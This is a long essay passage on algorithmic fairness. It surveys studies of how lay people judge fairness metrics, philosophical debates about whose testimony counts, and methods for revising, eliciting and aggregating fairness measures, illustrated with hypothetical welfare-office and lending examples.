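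Cheng and colleagues got a different result when they interviewed eight social-work students and four parents at length about a model that predicts child maltreatment. The model was similar to one that Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses when screening calls to its child abuse hotline. For each of five characteristics, including the child's age and the family's race, participants said whether a fair model should meet equalized odds, whether it should meet demographic parity, and whether it should ignore the characteristic. They supported equalized odds in 67% of their answers, demographic parity in 43% and ignoring the characteristic in 42%. They rarely all agreed about how to treat particular pairs of children.

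The participants' reasons are more useful than the percentages. One parent feared that a model given a family's race would leave room for systemic racism, while a student wanted the model to have this information so that it could prioritise people of colour. Both were worried about racism but disagreed about what would reduce it, which is partly a factual question. However, the sample was a weak guide to the views of affected families. Only one of the twelve participants identified as Black, although much of the controversy concerns Black children, and the researchers did not specifically recruit parents whom an agency had investigated.

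Later work gave participants more options and found a less tidy pattern than these two studies might suggest, in which people want demographic parity in some fields and equalized odds in others. For *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 people without AI training for individual sessions of nearly two hours. Participants examined a model that used German records with 20 features to rate credit applicants. They picked the features on which the model should not discriminate, ranked them, chose or invented a fairness measure for each, and set the most unfairness they would accept.

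Four of the 30 cared only about whether the model used the right information to judge who could afford a loan, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. The other 26, who focused on outcomes, produced 128 pairs of features and measures. Luo and colleagues compare their choices with common expert practice:

| | Common expert practice | The 26 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Features to check | Age, gender and foreign-worker status | 19 of the 20 features at least once, about six per person |
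| Measure | Often demographic parity | Counterfactual fairness in 31 pairs, a measure of their own in 28, demographic parity in none |
| Same measure for every feature | Usually | 6 of 26 people |
| Largest acceptable gap | 10% or 20% | Mostly below 6% |

Counterfactual fairness, as the researchers explained it, means that a prediction stays the same when one fact about a person changes and the others do not. Many participants liked it because it removes the influence of facts they considered irrelevant. Fifteen of them wanted to protect people from discrimination based on whether they had given a telephone number. One participant called that "just nonsense" as a basis for credit. Anti-discrimination law does not cover people without telephones, so a standard audit would not compare their outcomes with other people's.

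The strict limits are harder to interpret. A 5% limit on predictions that change with a person's age measures something different from a 5% gap between two groups' error rates, and participants gave up nothing by asking for less unfairness. Most were also young, and the researchers recruited partly through university channels. Still, the study shows that experts can leave out features and measures that lay people care about. In a related study, *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) helped 18 people build their own criteria.

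Lay people also disagree among themselves about which fairness measure to use. In *EARN Fairness* (2024), 18 participants reached no consensus, and equal opportunity (equal true positive rates) and equalized odds each had one supporter. For *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders* (2024), Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues surveyed 1,000 people in each of four countries about hiring and awards. Respondents' choices differed more by nationality than by gender or religion. Japanese and American respondents most often chose equal opportunity, while French respondents favoured selecting the same number of people from each group, regardless of group size.

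National politics or confusion, or both, may explain the French result. Only 1,533 of the 4,000 respondents answered at least half of the eight comprehension questions correctly, including just 241 of the 1,000 in France. Someone guessing among four options on every question would have about an 11% chance of scoring that well, so a good part of the French respondents who did so could have been lucky. Equal numbers is also the easiest measure to understand.

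Some disagreements about fairness are not due to misunderstanding. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 1,193 people on hiring and bail decisions. Participants of all political views and races approved of algorithms that treated groups alike and condemned those that favoured privileged groups, but they disagreed about algorithms that favoured historically marginalised groups. In hiring, liberals rated these as highly as neutral algorithms, whereas conservatives rated them as badly as discriminatory ones. In bail decisions, the split was between racial minorities and the majority. The researchers traced these disagreements to different beliefs about who, if anyone, is marginalised. Telling participants about past discrimination did not change their ratings.

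### How stable the answers are

A person's judgment of fairness may change with the explanation they are given. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, 2025) cites research in which the public interpreted the same measure differently depending on how researchers described it. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of earlier experiments, reports that explanations lowered perceived fairness when they revealed an unequal distribution and raised it when they revealed an equal one. In *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (2025), the way researchers presented a division of goods also affected how fair it seemed.

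Revising a judgement in response to new information can be sensible, but it does not always improve the judgement. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people, most of them familiar with machine learning, to rate imaginary systems for detecting cancer in two races. When participants did not know how accuracy differed between the races, they preferred systems that were equally accurate for both. After learning that a model trained on one race alone was, say, 88% accurate and a model trained on the other 78%, they tended to rate a combined system highest if it kept this difference.

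Participants even tended to rate it above a system that was 88% accurate for both races, though this preference was statistically weaker. The equal system would have helped one race without harming the other. Perhaps participants doubted that anyone could build it, or treated the original figures as a baseline. Taken at face value, their preference is hard to defend, and a hospital should not adopt it as a target just because a survey found it.

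People also change their answers when asked the same question again. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeatedly asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Over two weeks, participants changed their answers about 10–18% of the time in controversial cases and hardly ever in easy ones. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, followed 404 people over three to five sessions and found average rates of change of 6–20%, with more changes when the choice involved more trade-offs. Some participants seemed to simplify their reasoning over time, while others varied without a clear pattern.

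This matters most when opinion is closely divided. Suppose 25 applicants split 13 to 12 between two measures, and each has an independent 15% chance of answering differently next week. The chance that the majority will switch sides is roughly 40%, compared with well under 1% if the split is 20 to 5. An office should therefore treat a narrow majority as a tie, repeat some questions later, and ask people who change their answers why. The later answer deserves more weight if the person gives a reason like "I hadn't thought about people with irregular wages," but not if they say "I was tired."

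Consultation with affected groups should check whether participants understand what they are choosing. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers a dashboard with four fairness measures for a job-recommendation system. Most participants correctly identified the most disadvantaged group, though the dashboard may have made this easy by using colour coding and listing the groups with the worst results. Their median score on a test of understanding was only 39.6% before the tasks and 43.2% afterwards, and people who felt they understood did not reliably score higher. It therefore seems wiser to ask applicants what happened to them and which outcomes they find acceptable than to ask them to vote for a formula.

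### Do disadvantaged people see more?

*Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) objects that research on lay opinion implicitly treats people as good judges of what is actually fair, and so uses their answers as a "ground truth" for testing formulas. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether people at the bottom of a social order are better placed than others to judge fairness.

Standpoint theory, which feminist philosophers such as Nancy Hartsock and Sandra Harding developed in the 1980s, holds that people disadvantaged by an arrangement can be better placed to understand it than those who run it or benefit from it. Someone applying for benefits has to learn how officials read a bank statement, because a misunderstanding can stop the money, while an official can do the job for years without learning how anyone gets through a month without it. People who benefit from an arrangement also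 have less reason to look for its faults. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins described how Black domestic workers came to know white families intimately while remaining outsiders in their homes, which let them see things that neither the families nor other outsiders could.

Most standpoint theorists think people reach this insight by comparing experiences and working out what causes them, not automatically through hardship. One southerner who is investigated may blame bad luck, but twenty who meet at a tenants' association may notice that they all have irregular wages. That gives the office a hypothesis to test in its own data.

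Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) explains why such knowledge often goes unheard. Prejudice may lead listeners to believe someone less than they should, as when an official assumes that benefit claimants exaggerate. People may also lack a shared concept for what has happened to them. Fricker's example is Carmita Wood, who left a job at Cornell University in the 1970s because of a professor's sexual advances. The term "sexual harassment" was not yet in use, so Wood cited personal reasons when she applied for unemployment benefit, and the authorities rejected her claim. A complaint form that lists only known problems can likewise leave people without a way to describe what happened to them.

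What people say can also be misleading, because people who expect little may stop wanting more or stop noticing what they lack. Philosophers call the result adaptive preferences. Amartya Sen cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, in which about half of widowers but fewer than 3% of widows described their health as poor or indifferent. Sen did not conclude that the widows were healthier. Someone who has lived with intrusive inspections for years may likewise tell an interviewer that the inspections are no trouble.

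This problem casts more doubt on reports of satisfaction than on complaints. If hardship teaches people to accept too little, those who complain may be understating the harm. The philosopher Serene Khader adds that apparent acceptance is often a sensible bargain, as when an applicant puts up with home visits because the alternative is no money. Calling that preference defective would insult the applicant and give officials an excuse to ignore what else they say. A better check is to ask what people would choose if refusing a visit did not delay payment, and compare their answers with those of people who have stopped claiming and no longer fear the office.

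Relying on spokespeople creates another difficulty. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò accepts that social position affects what people know, but criticises deferring to whichever member of a marginalised group is present. Education, money and connections influence who is present, so deference can direct attention to the concerns of a group's better-off members. It also lets listeners avoid responsibility for judging what to do. Táíwò adds that suffering does not reliably make people wise or concerned for others.

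Defenders of deference can argue that officials who judge for themselves have often done it badly, and that an imperfect spokesperson is better than none. That is a good reason to invite spokespeople, but they may not speak for everyone. The office can check by comparing them with its applicants. If nine of ten spokespeople have secure housing and only half of applicants do, the office should look for people in hostels before it treats housing as a minor issue. It can also ask spokespeople who in their group disagrees with them, and then talk to those people.

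The weight an applicant's testimony deserves depends on what it is about. Applicants are usually the best witnesses to what happened to them and how much it hurt. They are less able to say why the model flagged them, or whether it treated others better, because they cannot see its workings or other people's files. When they argue that a target is unfair, the council should judge the argument on its merits. Standpoint theorists may answer that comfortable councillors will misjudge the merits too. They may be right, but the council has to give reasons with its vote, which should make such misjudgements easier to spot.

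Táíwò's example of a better approach is Flint, Michigan. After the city changed its water supply in 2014, residents complained that the new water was foul and making them ill, but state officials insisted that it was safe. Residents needed the lead out of their water more than they needed officials to defer to them. They worked with scientists who had laboratories, and in 2015 tests of samples that residents had collected showed dangerous levels of lead. Welfare applicants who suspect that the model unfairly disadvantages people with irregular wages could use similar help from an independent analyst with access to the office's data.

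## Turning complaints into a changed measure

Suppose an independent analyst gets access to the welfare office's data and confirms the applicants' suspicion that the model wrongly flags people with irregular wages far more often than people on a steady salary. The office still has to decide what to change, and that depends on exactly what the applicants object to.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, borrow a distinction from the social sciences between an idea and the observable thing an analyst picks to stand for it. Analysts need such a stand-in for fairness because, like a teacher's effectiveness, it can't be observed directly. In their view, the two sides in the COMPAS dispute seemed to disagree about formulas but held different ideas of fairness, so a better calculation could not have settled the dispute. They add that putting a dispute about values into mathematics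 makes it harder for the people affected to take part.

A measure usually has an idea behind it, a definition of that idea, and a number calculated from the definition, and a complaint can be about any of the three. In Britain's Universal Credit system, the problem was the number. The system added up the wages that reached a claimant within a one-month period, so someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit. Those claimants could accept that benefits should depend on monthly income and still object to the total. In an American model for choosing patients for extra care, the problem was the definition. Its designers wanted to help the patients with the greatest needs, but they defined need as expected cost, and Black patients had cost less than white patients who were equally ill. Only 18% of the patients it picked were Black.

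To find out what a complaint is about, the office can ask whether the person would still object if every figure were accurate. If the person would no longer object, the office should correct its records and can keep its target. If the person would still object, the office can ask whether a different definition of the harm or the outcome would help. Someone who says it wouldn't probably disagrees with the office about what fairness is.

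Suppose that in a second city, 1,000 people in the east and 1,000 in the west apply for benefits. Of these, 800 easterners and 600 westerners are honest, meaning that their applications contain no serious error. The office's target is an equal false positive share of 15%, so the model wrongly flags 150 people on each side. The westerners complain because an honest applicant in the west has a 25% risk of a needless investigation, compared with 18.75% in the east.

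Truong and colleagues offer a way to take such a disagreement apart. They developed it for generative AI, but it extends an older account of fairness in predictions. It asks what the harm or benefit is, which facts about people should make no difference to it (morally arbitrary factors), and which facts can justify unequal treatment (morally decisive factors). Fairness then requires

F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d)

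where b is the harm or benefit, F is how likely each amount of it is, s and s′ are groups that differ only in arbitrary ways, and d stands for the decisive factors. In words, people who are alike in the ways that matter should have the same prospects.

Here the harm is a needless investigation, and both parties agree that the side of the city should make no difference. They disagree about which factors, if any, are decisive (d). If honesty is decisive, the office must compare only honest people with each other, which gives equal false positive rates. If nothing is decisive, it must compare everyone, which gives equal false positive shares. The westerners' complaint is therefore about the idea of fairness, and auditing the files cannot resolve it. In the first city, the southerners wanted the opposite change, from rates to shares.

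### What the office can change

| Change | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Another quantity | The measure counts something other than what hurts people | Count weeks without benefit instead of flags |
| Other groups | The harm falls on people the measure does not compare | Compare irregular wages with steady ones |
| Another condition | The measure compares the wrong people within each group | Compare honest applicants instead of all applicants |
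| Another threshold | The permitted gap is too wide for the harm, or so narrow that chance can break it | Allow a gap of 5 points instead of zero |
| A comparison with the existing process | People ask whether the model has made things worse | Compare the model's wrong flags with the caseworkers' |
| A limit for every group | People object to how much they suffer, whatever happens to others | Wrongly flag at most 15% of honest applicants on each side |

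Thresholds deserve more thought than they usually get. If honest people on both sides of the second city had exactly the same 20% risk, chance alone would still produce a gap of more than 2 points in the office's figures about a third of the time. An office that insisted on a gap of zero would keep adjusting its model in response to noise. The threshold should also depend on the stakes. Truong and colleagues suggest that offensive replies 1% of the time might be tolerable in a general chatbot but not in one that supports people with mental illness.

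Michelle Lee and Luciano Floridi recommend changing the measure to compare the model with the existing process. Suppose caseworkers used to flag 30% of honest westerners and 20% of honest easterners. The model flags 25% and 18.75%, so it is better for both groups and the gap is smaller. This is a good answer to someone who wants the caseworkers back, but a poor one to the westerners, who can say that the office treated them badly before and still does. The comparison also goes out of date, because after a few years nobody knows what the caseworkers would have done.

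An accurate measure may need changing because of what people do with it. Jacobs and Wallach, following the psychologist Samuel Messick, count the consequences of using a measurement as part of its validity. When American school districts began to judge teachers by changes in test scores, some schools manipulated the scores and teachers taught to the test. Likewise, if an office counts only home visits, its staff may send long questionnaires instead.

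### Who gains and who loses

The second city's office is considering replacing its target with either equal false positive rates of 20% or a 15% ceiling on the share of honest people the model wrongly flags on either side. Flagging fewer people also means missing more real cases. The last column assumes that the model catches 70% of real cases on a side where it wrongly flags 25% of honest people, 66% where it wrongly flags 20%, 65% where it wrongly flags 18.75% (the easterners' present rate), and 60% where it wrongly flags 15%.

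| Target | Honest easterners flagged | Honest westerners flagged | Real cases caught, out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal false positive share of 15% | 150 | 150 | 410 |
| Equal false positive rates of 20% | 160 | 120 | 396 |
| Ceiling of 15% of honest people | 120 | 90 | 360 |

With equal rates, the office would flag 30 fewer honest westerners but 10 more honest easterners, and it would miss 14 more real cases. The easterners would then have a complaint too, though not an obviously good one, since each of them would run the same risk of being flagged as an honest westerner.

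The ceiling spares 30 honest easterners and 60 honest westerners, and raises nobody's risk. It also misses the most cases, 50 more than now. Taxpayers pay for these, or other claimants do if the budget is fixed. The office therefore cannot claim that nobody loses from the ceiling, even though every honest applicant would be safer when applying.

Whichever replacement it chooses, the office must also stay within the legal limits on separate cut-offs.

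### Levelling down

A target of equal rates can make an improvement look like a setback. When the first city's retrained model spared more southerners than northerners from needless investigation, the office could have restored equal rates by needlessly investigating 15 more southerners. A ceiling that both groups already met would give the office no reason to do so.

Levelling down means making better-off people worse off for the sake of equality, without helping anyone else. Philosophers use it to object to the view that equality is valuable in itself, since that view implies that levelling down is good in at least one respect. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that software for enforcing parity routinely levels down.

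Their main example is a model that screens for lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients. Suppose it catches 60% of them, against 80% among white patients. The hospital can change some doubtful "low risk" predictions for Black patients to "high risk", which catches more cancers but leads to more unnecessary scans. Perhaps it gets to 70% before the extra false alarms become unacceptable. It could then close the remaining gap by changing some white patients from "high risk" to "low risk". Of every 1,000 white patients who will develop cancer, the model would miss 100 more, and no Black patient would be better off.

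Fairness software can make one group worse off without any engineer intending it. The software searches for the most accurate model that satisfies the parity condition. Changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have some of these. Changing a few in each group usually reduces accuracy less than changing many in one, so the software raises one group's results and lowers the other's. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example of Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit, with three different parity targets, and the better-off group ended up worse off each time. They also cite research on image recognition in which most methods narrowed the gap in true positive rates by reducing the average rate for every group. Reports that give only the size of the gap hide these losses, so an office should always publish each group's figure.

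Levelling down is not always wrong. American colleges have long spent lavishly on men's sport, and most could not afford to spend as much on women, so equality may require cutting the men's budget. In that case the women gain something. The meaning of the act can matter too. When Jackson, Mississippi, had to desegregate its swimming pools, it closed them to avoid sharing them, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1971. When a lawsuit tried to stop Benton County, Oregon, from marrying same-sex couples, the county suspended marriage licences for everyone until the courts had decided, in order to help extend marriage to those couples. Mittelstadt and colleagues doubt that such justifications often fit machine learning, where most levelling down is accidental and nobody has tried to defend it.

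Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose "minimum rate constraints", which require every group to get at least a set level of some benefit, such as a true positive rate of 75%. The second city's ceiling is a constraint of this kind, because wrongly flagging at most 15% of honest people is the same as leaving at least 85% of them alone. Making the easterners worse off can never help the office meet it. Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that, for a given size of gap, levelling up usually reduces accuracy more than ordinary parity methods do. The method also doesn't determine where to set the minimum, which they think people should decide for each use.

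Unlike parity, a limit allows large gaps between groups. A model that wrongly flagged 2% of honest easterners and 15% of honest westerners would pass. If most westerners belonged to one ethnic minority, they could fairly say that the city treats them as suspects, and Mittelstadt and colleagues themselves count stigma as a harm. The researchers do not object to using parity measures as a warning. An office could therefore use the limit as its target and still investigate the cause of any large gap, without promising to close it by whatever means are easiest.

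### Learning a measure from choices between models

In all these cases the office writes the options and applicants react to them. Researchers have also tried to start from people's judgements and infer the measure that best fits them. One approach, metric elicitation, began with *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2018). It assumes that people find it hard to express their values as numbers but can say which of two models they prefer.

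The simplest version ignores groups. For a cancer test, it assumes that a person scores models by the formula

score = a × (healthy people cleared) + (1 − a) × (cancers caught)

with both quantities as shares of all patients, and tries to find a. Take a patient whose chance of having cancer is p. A flag is worth (1 − a) × p on average, and a clearance is worth a × (1 − p). The flag is worth more when p is greater than a, so the best model for this person flags everyone whose estimated chance is above a. Finding the person's values is then the same as finding their favourite cut-off.

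The program begins with models that use cut-offs of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%. The person compares each with the next, and the answers show which half of the range contains the favourite. The program repeats this within that half. After five rounds, or about 20 comparisons, the remaining range is about 3 percentage points wide.

*Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) was the first study to try this on real people. Ten participants in their twenties compared breast cancer models, shown as flow charts and bar charts. All ten thought missing a cancer was worse than raising a false alarm, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. Their choices implied that it was anywhere from about 2 to about 31 times worse. The researchers then tested each person's formula on 15 further comparisons, and it matched the person's choices 73% to 100%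 of the time. They had no simpler method to compare it with, so it is hard to judge how good that result is. The participants also said it would have helped to know what each mistake costs a patient, which suggests they lacked some of the most important information when choosing.

Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, extend the method to groups. They assume that a person wants to minimise

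cost = (1 − λ) × (weighted error rates) + λ × (weighted gaps between groups)

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much the person cares about gaps compared with errors. The program works in three stages:

1. It offers pairs of models in which every group has the same error rates. There are no gaps, so the choices reveal how bad the person thinks each kind of error is.
2. It offers pairs in which the groups differ, and works out which gaps bother the person most.
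3. It varies errors and gaps together to find λ.

A resident of the second city who looks only at wrong flags might choose between two models. The first wrongly flags 20% of honest people on both sides. The second wrongly flags 10% in the east and 15% in the west, which is 12.1% overall with a gap of 5 points. The first model's penalty is (1 − λ) × 20, and the second's is (1 − λ) × 12.1 + λ × 5. A resident who picks the first must therefore have a λ above 0.61. Choosing between the next pair of models narrows the range further.

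This resident has chosen a model that is worse for honest people on both sides, so the method will record a preference for levelling down. It also cannot record some reasonable views. In the formula, each extra point of error counts the same, whether it takes a group from 5% to 6% or from 15% to 16%. The formula therefore cannot represent the view that nobody should face more than 15% error, but the program will still produce weights for a person who holds it. Someone must also specify the groups in advance, so the method would not have identified people with irregular wages as a group.

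Hiranandani and colleagues say that one expert, a panel or all the users could answer the questions. They also suggest that a website could run two models and treat people's engagement as their preference. Treating engagement as preference would be a mistake in a welfare office, where applicants keep coming because they need the money.

### Rules from judgements about people

Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, ask participants to compare individuals instead of models. A participant might see the files of a cleaner with three employers and a clerk with a steady salary, and choose one of four answers: a fair system must treat them the same, must treat the cleaner at least as well, must treat the clerk at least as well, or may treat them differently.

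Each of the first three answers becomes a constraint. If the cleaner must do at least as well as the clerk, the model may not give the cleaner a higher chance of a flag. A model can rarely satisfy every constraint exactly, so the designers set two allowances. The first is a margin for each pair. If a cleaner has a 50% chance of a flag and a clerk has a 20% chance, the gap is 30 points, which exceeds a 10-point margin by 20 points. The second is a limit on the average excess over all pairs. The program then searches for the most accurate model within both allowances. Jung and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a model that meets these limits on the files it was trained on will also roughly meet them for new people.

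In a test of the method, 43 undergraduates each saw 50 random pairs of defendants from the COMPAS data. The students saw each defendant's age, race, sex, charge and criminal record, but not whether the defendant was rearrested, and marked the pairs they thought the model should treat equally. Without these constraints, the model was wrong about 32% of defendants. It could nearly satisfy some students' constraints with few extra mistakes, but other students' constraints pushed its error rate towards 50%, no better than tossing a coin. The number of constraints explained only part of this difference. Among students who gave about 16, error rates still differed by nearly 8 percentage points.

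These students were not defendants, and Jung and colleagues warn against using the results to change COMPAS. They suggest asking prisoners. The study does show that people can express a view of fairness without naming a group or a formula, which would suit an applicant who knows only that the office treated a neighbour better. The drawback is the long list of pairs this produces. The students produced 1,432 constraints between them, which a council would struggle to debate in public the way it can debate a 15% ceiling.

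### Building criteria directly

A third approach is to help people write the measure themselves. Luo and colleagues did this with 18 participants in Glasgow, in sessions of about 95 minutes on a model that rates credit applicants. Participants first said in their own words what fairness meant to them. The researchers then explained eight standard measures as examples. Participants turned their ideas into criteria with a tool that let them use a standard measure, combine several, or make a new one. When the tool could not express an idea, the researchers wrote the code on the spot. Finally, participants saw whether the model met their criteria.

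Most participants started from the facts about each applicant that the model used and asked who might suffer from each one. Thirteen tried to imagine other people's situations, and five drew on their own, including an immigrant whom a lender had once rejected. Participants also redrew the groups. One wanted to protect people over 65 as well as those under 25, although experts working with these data usually protect only the young.

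The 18 participants produced 47 criteria:

| Kind of criterion | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A standard measure | 15 | Equal true positive rates for unskilled and other workers |
| Several standard measures together | 8 | Men and women get good ratings equally often, and changing a person's sex never changes the rating |
| A new measure of outcomes | 6 | Equal error rates for foreign and other workers, but only among people with short loans and bad credit |
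| A rule about how the model decides | 18 | The model must not use sex, foreign-worker status or telephone ownership |

The last row matters most for anyone revising a target. More than a third of the criteria were about which facts the model may use and how much each may count, and no gap between groups can express that. An office that translates every complaint into a gap will lose these criteria. But a rule against using a fact does not guarantee the result people hope for, because a model can often predict a person's sex or origin from other details.

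Participants also decided what counts as passing. Most set limits between 0% and 20%, and two wanted different limits for different situations. Of the 13 who ranked their criteria or set rules for combining them, eight required a certain number to pass, including two who required all of them to pass. The others required only their top priorities to pass, because they doubted that a bank could meet every criterion.

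This method gives people the most freedom and the most help, but a researcher who turns a vague remark into a formula may influence the result. Few participants were people the system had failed, since 12 of the 18 had already had a loan approved. The 18 participants produced 47 criteria, and the bank has no way yet to choose among them.

### Combining views that conflict

The obvious way to combine views is to average them. Suppose the welfare office can cap only one kind of harm, and asks ten applicants to rate each harm from 0 to 10. Seven rent their own homes and three live in hostels. The hostel residents can lose their place if an official visits, but late benefits hardly matter to them because the city pays their rent directly.

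| | Each of seven tenants | Each of three hostel residents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment | 6 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Home visit | 2 | 9 | 4.1 |

The office would put the ceiling on late payments. It would also record home visits as a moderate harm, though none of the ten described them that way. Higher scores from the three hostel residents would not change where the ceiling goes. If all three gave home visits a 10, the average would rise to 4.4, and late payments would still come first.

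The same thing can happen inside an algorithm, where it is harder to see. Jung and colleagues weight each constraint by the share of people who hold it. If three people in ten say that a hostel resident must do at least as well as a tenant, violating that constraint counts 0.3 times as much as violating one that everyone holds. A program that can't satisfy every constraint will tend to violate the minority's first. When Jung and colleagues let the program choose which of all the students' constraints to violate, it could return to its best accuracy by violating only about a quarter of them. This is convenient for the designer, but it would matter a great deal whose constraints were violated.

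*Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2019) treats judgements about pairs as subjective and noisy, and says that combining many users' judgements can reduce the problem. This works for slips and passing moods, but not for the hostel residents, whose answers differ from the tenants' because their lives are different. Before averaging, an office should check whether the people who disagree with the majority have something in common. If they do, it has probably found a group that its measure ought to compare.

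The best-known attempt to combine views by voting is WeBuildAI, which Min Kyung Lee and colleagues described in 2019. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes on donated food, to decide which organizations should receive each donation. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff took part. Each participant built a model of their own views, either by choosing between pairs of possible recipients, from which a program learned, or by writing scoring rules, and kept whichever version represented them better. For each donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings with a Borda count. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none. The researchers reported a fairer distribution of food, and staff discovered inconsistencies in their own past decisions.

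A Borda count gives a minority more influence than a simple majority vote, because second and third places count. But it records the order of people's preferences, not their strength. Suppose the ten applicants rank three harms, the third being requests for documents. The tenants put late payment first, home visits second and documents last. The hostel residents put home visits first, documents second and late payment last. Late payment gets 14 points, home visits 13 and documents 3. A last place counts the same whether the person finds the harm trivial or just less bad than losing a home.

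The result also depends on who writes the list. The list could include a fourth harm, phone calls from the office, which the tenants rank last and the hostel residents rank third. Phone calls can't win, because all ten applicants think they matter less than home visits or documents. But first place would then be worth three points, and home visits would win by 23 to 21. An office that wanted a particular answer could get it by adding an option that can't win. Voters should therefore be able to add options and see the count with and without each one.

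Deliberation can change the options, which neither an average nor a vote can do. The tenants may not know that a home visit can get someone evicted from a hostel. Once they know, some may change their ratings, or someone may suggest that the office interview hostel residents elsewhere, which would leave the tenants no worse off. But three people cannot count on persuading seven, and the group may still disagree after a discussion, even if everyone is better informed.

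A veto would protect the hostel residents even if they persuaded nobody. They could block any measure that set no ceiling on home visits, and the tenants could block any that set none on late payments. If the office found the money, it would have to set a ceiling on both. As with any veto, the danger is that no measure passes and both harms stay without a ceiling.

For a public office, the most promising arrangement is to combine a vote with limits that the council agrees in advance. People would rank only the options within those limits, which would work like a veto for the hostel residents even if they didn't take part. The council would have to examine reasons and evidence to decide which harms are serious enough for a limit, since otherwise any small group could claim one for a mild annoyance. The limits may also be incompatible. If the office doesn't have enough staff to keep both home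 visits and late payments within their limits, there is nothing left to vote on, and the council must either pay for more staff or raise a limit and explain why to the people it was protecting.

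## Testing a revised target over time

The second city's office can test its 15% ceiling by running the model on last year's applications. If the model would have wrongly flagged at most 15% of honest people on each side, the office could have met the target last year. That does not show that the target is right, because last year's applicants did not live under it. New decisions change people's circumstances and their reasons for applying, and next year's data will reflect both. In the first city, the figures can improve because southerners stop claiming for fear of home visits. In Amsterdam, officials adjusted a welfare model for fairness on past data, but it showed new gaps in a live pilot.

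### Loans that help and loans that hurt

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, worked out how a parity rule in lending affects borrowers afterwards. In their model, a higher credit score means a better chance of repaying. The bank chooses a cut-off for each group to maximise profit while obeying any fairness rule. Borrowers who repay gain points, borrowers who default lose points, and refused applicants keep their scores. The paper measures the change in the whole group's average score.

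In the simulation, a borrower gains 75 points for repaying and loses 150 for defaulting. For a borrower with probability p of repaying, the expected change is 75p − 150(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above two thirds. Suppose 300 women apply to a lender, of whom 100 have a 90% chance of repaying, 100 have a 75% chance and 100 have a 30% chance.

| Women approved | Average change in score, all 300 women |
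|---|---|
| The 100 safest | +17.5 |
| The 200 safest | +23.75 |
| All 300 | −3.75 |

If a default costs the lender four times what a repaid loan earns, a loan is profitable only when the chance of repayment is above 80%. Without a fairness rule, the lender therefore approves the 100 safest applicants. Demographic parity requires it to approve men and women at the same rate. If that rate is two thirds, women's average score rises more than it would without the rule. At a rate of about 95%, their average score doesn't change, and at 100% it falls.

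Liu and colleagues ran the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times its profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers. When a default cost ten times the profit, the bank was more cautious with everyone, and demographic parity didn't lower that average. Requiring equal true positive rates didn't lower it in either case, but Liu and colleagues also found settings in which that measure does harm and demographic parity helps, so the results don't rank the two measures.

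They also depend on how accurately the bank estimates repayment. If it underestimates a group's ability to repay, parity is more likely to help, because the extra borrowers are more likely to repay than the bank expects. The model covers only one round of lending and uses a credit score to measure how well someone is doing.

In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) tested whether the lender can gain too, using similar credit data to simulate 500,000 applicants who come back after the first round of decisions. One policy was designed to reduce refusals in whichever group had more of them. With the same 75-point gain and 150-point loss, it lowered the cut-off for Black applicants from about 655 to about 580 and left the cut-off for white applicants unchanged. In the second round, the lender lost less money and refused fewer Black applicants, because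 people just below the break-even point cost little to accept and those who repay come back as safer customers. A policy designed to close the gap between groups also raised the cut-off for white applicants, and the lender then did best by ignoring fairness.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to help the worse-off group without levelling down, but the comparison counts only the second round, so it leaves out what the lender loses on the extra loans in the first. The simulation also deducts 50 points from every refused applicant, whereas Liu and colleagues deduct none. With that deduction, a loan becomes better for the applicant than a refusal at a 44% chance of repayment rather than 67%.

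Valdrighi and colleagues also show how a measure can improve because people are doing worse. In one simulation, scores never rise and a default lowers them by 150 points. Lending to more Black applicants therefore lowers their scores, so the lender can correctly refuse more of them next time, and its accuracy goes up. True positive rates have a similar weakness. If a refusal damages someone's finances badly enough, that person can no longer repay a loan and stops counting as wrongly refused.

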